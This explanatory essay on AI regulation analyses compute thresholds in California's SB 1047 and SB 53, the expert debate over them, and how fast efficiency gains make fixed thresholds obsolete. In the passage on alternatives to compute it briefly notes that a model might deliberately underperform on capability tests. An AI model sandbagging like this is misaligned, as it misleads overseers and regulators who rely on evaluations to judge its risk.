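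Large developers had a more legitimate worry about timing. The bill specified that cloud prices be taken from the start of training, but it did not say which year's compute threshold applied to a model. Suppose a company begins training a model with 8 × 10^25 operations in late 2027, when the threshold is 10^26, and a new rule lowers the threshold to 7.5 × 10^25 before the model's release. The company could hardly carry out duties that were due before training began. The Agency might have solved this by applying each new threshold only to later training runs, but the bill did not require it to.

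The final version set fixed cost floors but no fixed upper limit on the compute threshold. If a governor disliked the law, an Agency and a Board majority loyal to that governor could have tried to raise the threshold to 10^28 operations, freeing nearly every developer from the law's duties. That much compute would have cost about $14 billion at $2 an hour. The Office of Administrative Law or a court could have rejected such a rule if models below the new threshold plainly posed a significant risk, but the evidence would have had to be strong, and a court could have ruled only if someone sued.

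## The dispute over fixed compute cutoffs

While California legislators were amending SB 1047, AI researchers were arguing about whether any law should depend on training compute. Neither side thought compute measured danger well, but they disagreed about whether it was good enough to identify which models deserve a closer look, and whether a number written into law could stay useful for long.

### Compute as a first filter

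*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses, but still the best initial filter available. Under their proposal, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions could start at the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

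SB 1047 only partly fits this scheme. Its ban on releasing a model depended on the risk that remained after testing, as Heim and Koessler would have wanted. But the requirements for a shutdown capability, yearly audits and compliance statements depended only on compute and cost, and after the Assembly removed the limited duty exemption in June, developers could not avoid them by showing good test results. The EU AI Act lets a company argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold. California officials could have exempted a harmless model only by raising the threshold for everyone, so an outdated threshold would have been a bigger problem there than in the EU.

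Like the Assembly's privacy committee, Heim and Koessler thought a threshold might have to move up or down over time. They saw a dilemma in lowering it. Better training methods are a reason to do so, but they also let startups and universities train capable models, so a regulator who lowers the threshold as methods improve will cover more and more of these organizations.

Raising the threshold as chips get cheaper would spare smaller companies, but a model trained with 10^26 operations is just as dangerous when it costs less to train. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needed updating, much more often than under SB 1047's yearly rule.

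The case for compute thresholds also rests on an empirical claim, made in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If that is true, a threshold near the top of the range will cover the models in which new dangers first appear, even if many smaller models are more capable than their compute suggests.

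### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody could tell whether a given threshold was set at the right level.

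Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. One example is Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. This is less damaging to compute thresholds than it looks, because weights are not operations. The developers reported training the two models on about 15 trillion and 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that gives

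Llama-3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations;

Falcon 180B: 6 × 1.8 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

Falcon had more than 22 times as many weights as Llama-3 but used only about five times as much compute. Falcon came out in September 2023 and Llama-3 the following April, and a fivefold saving in seven months is still a problem for a fixed threshold. The example is better evidence for Hooker's claim that the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly than for the claim that regulators can learn little from compute.

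Hooker complained that laws counted operations without specifying how to count them, which left loopholes. Heim and Koessler thought the details were not critical as long as the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far above or below the threshold, but a developer close to 10^26 operations could stay under it by choosing a favourable counting method.

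Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* added that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute. This is true, but the effect is probably minor, since a company facing a $100 million training bill already has a strong reason to do so.

Hooker recommended a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, along with a risk index combining several measures. SB 1047's early similar-performance test compared every model with those of 2024, whereas a percentile threshold would change as new models were released. However, it would cover the same share of models every year, whether or not they were dangerous. Heim and Koessler discussed a similar option, a threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, but they wanted regulators to be able to override it.

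The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26. For a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, its median forecast is only 14 to 16 newly covered models a year. On these forecasts, a fixed 10^26 threshold without a cost floor would eventually have applied to far more than the few developers legislators had in mind.

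### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom objected to a threshold based on cost and the number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. He argued that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he called adaptability critical. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later quoted his conclusion that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

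Newsom did not mention the yearly updates to the compute thresholds, so the complaint about adaptability was at least incomplete.

The point about small, specialised models was much stronger. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler reported an estimate that one existing model had already reached it. At the $2 chip rental price used in the earlier examples, that much compute costs about $140,000. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for biology, and its $100 million cost floor would have prevented the Agency from covering such a model.

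The Agency also could not have replaced compute with a better measure, since it could change only the two compute thresholds. If evidence in 2028 had shown that benchmark scores or the number of users predicted harm better, the Agency could have used it to justify a new threshold, but that threshold would still have been a count of operations. The updating clause therefore addressed Newsom's worry about an outdated number but not the objection to regulating by size.

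It is less clear whether Newsom had a workable alternative. Risk estimates and tests for dangerous abilities reflect lawmakers' concerns more directly than compute does, but Heim and Koessler pointed out that developers can test a model only during or after its development, too late for the first duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Companies can also choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform.

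### Two years of cheaper training

How fast does a compute threshold go out of date? Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after *t* years a developer can match a model that originally took 10^26 operations by using

10^26 / 6^*t* operations.

After two years this is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The next table also shows a rate half as fast, since such estimates are uncertain. The costs assume the same price of $2 per chip-hour as before and no fall in rental prices.

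| Years later | Operations needed, at sixfold a year | Cost of that compute | Operations needed, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

With a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer in the second year could stay outside the law while training a model equivalent to one that would originally have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations. Yearly revision helps, but even a threshold set exactly right each January will be about six times too high by December. If the regulator relies on evidence six months old, which is plausible given California's rulemaking procedure, the threshold starts the year about 2.4 times too high and ends it nearly 15 times too high.

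SB 1047's Agency would have fallen much further behind efficiency gains, because the cost floor left it little room to lower the threshold for new models. At $2 per GPU-hour, keeping up with sixfold annual gains would have brought the threshold down to that floor in about ten weeks.

Heim and Koessler defended thresholds by arguing that a threshold need not fall faster than training efficiency improves, and could fall more slowly. A model trained with 2.8 × 10^24 operations in the second year can do roughly what the best-funded developers' models could do two years earlier, so people have had time to study such models and defend against them. If those models proved harmless, a regulator has no reason to lower the threshold to keep covering them, and should concentrate on models with new abilities.

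This reply holds only if the threshold still covers the models with new abilities, and evidence from Anthropic suggests that 10^26 operations no longer does so reliably. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. If SB 1047 had been in force, its original threshold would have missed these models, even though they were the kind of new, highly capable model that the bill's supporters wanted developers to test.

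Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for one group of Claude models, and considered what would have to change if the real figure were four times lower. The estimate was difficult partly because he didn't know which number format Anthropic had used, which supports Hooker's complaint about vague counting. If the Agency had relied on public estimates for its first rule, it might well have concluded that these models were safely above the threshold and left it unchanged.

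Compute may still matter despite this evidence. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the statement about Claude covered only "most" models, so some could be larger. Nesov guessed that the most capable Claude models exceeded 10^26 operations, and argued that a newer model of that class would need at least that much even with more efficient methods. If he is right, a threshold somewhat below 10^26 might still separate the leading models from the rest. A rule tied to the largest training run could set the threshold at that level, but only if developers had to report how much compute they used.

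No alternative measure has proved clearly better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods. Kaplan replied that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

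### Reinforcement learning and compute in use

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat behaviour that earns rewards. A law's compute count can also leave out this stage, depending on which operations count as training.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would require constant remeasurement. But they acknowledged that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

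Leaving out the later stages looks harder to defend now that companies deliberately choose how to divide compute between those stages and pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described a choice between spending compute on pretraining, post-training and running models. Around GPT-5's release in summer 2025, companies lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also running their models and experiments, so they made pretraining a lower priority.

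However, the 2026 Claude models were below 10^26 even with reinforcement learning counted. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that Kaplan's figure already included it.

Compute used to run a model is a harder problem. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and a program selects the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warns that this might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it.

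 The 2025 paper also notes a limit: a model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

Lawmakers cannot fix this by adding the two kinds of compute, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know the total before training. The paper suggests that a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 might make compute thresholds workable. SB 1047's Agency could not have added one, because the bill allowed only one compute threshold for new models.

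Developers can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get comparable abilities while staying below a threshold. Distillation matters less when one company trains both models, because the larger one may already bring that company under the law. A competitor that distils somebody else's model could avoid the law entirely.

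Compute thresholds still have defenders. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for further evaluation. That defence is easier to accept when a law places only light requirements on the models it selects.

### What California enacted in SB 53

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Senator Wiener with the same 10^26 threshold. The law mainly requires developers to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so covering a harmless model does less damage. Its use of compute is therefore closer to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommended.

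Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The act's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cheaper computing could have exempted a large developer under SB 1047's cost floor, but it does not under this revenue condition, which applies to the company rather than the training run.

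Kaplan's figures still show a gap in SB 53. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has duties under the law, but it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model that also exceeds that threshold. A more efficient model below the threshold needs no such report, even if it is the most capable on the market.

An earlier draft gave the state more power to close such gaps. The July 8, 2025 text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027. The draft defined the term as anyone who had trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The regulations had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier, and the Attorney General had to consider how early, simply and verifiably a company could tell whether it was covered.

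This power was broader than the one in SB 1047 because it covered the whole definition, not just two compute figures. The Attorney General could apparently have replaced the compute test with another measure, which would have addressed Newsom's objection much better than SB 1047's clause. But if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could not add them to the definition and had to propose a solution to the Legislature instead.

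Legislators removed the power before the final vote. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", which also included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

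Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year and advise the Legislature on whether to change them. According to *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* on Public.Law, its recommendations should keep "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier of AI development and must take account of similar federal and international thresholds. The Department can recommend dropping the compute threshold altogether, but it cannot change the number itself. The European Commission, by comparison, can amend the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold and supplement its benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, without a new law.

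The advisory procedure has some merit. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence about AI risks before making further policy, and elected legislators would decide any extension of the law. But the procedure is slow. If the Department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature passes it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, training would be another six times as efficient by then.

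The first assessment is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of required reports listed none as filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).
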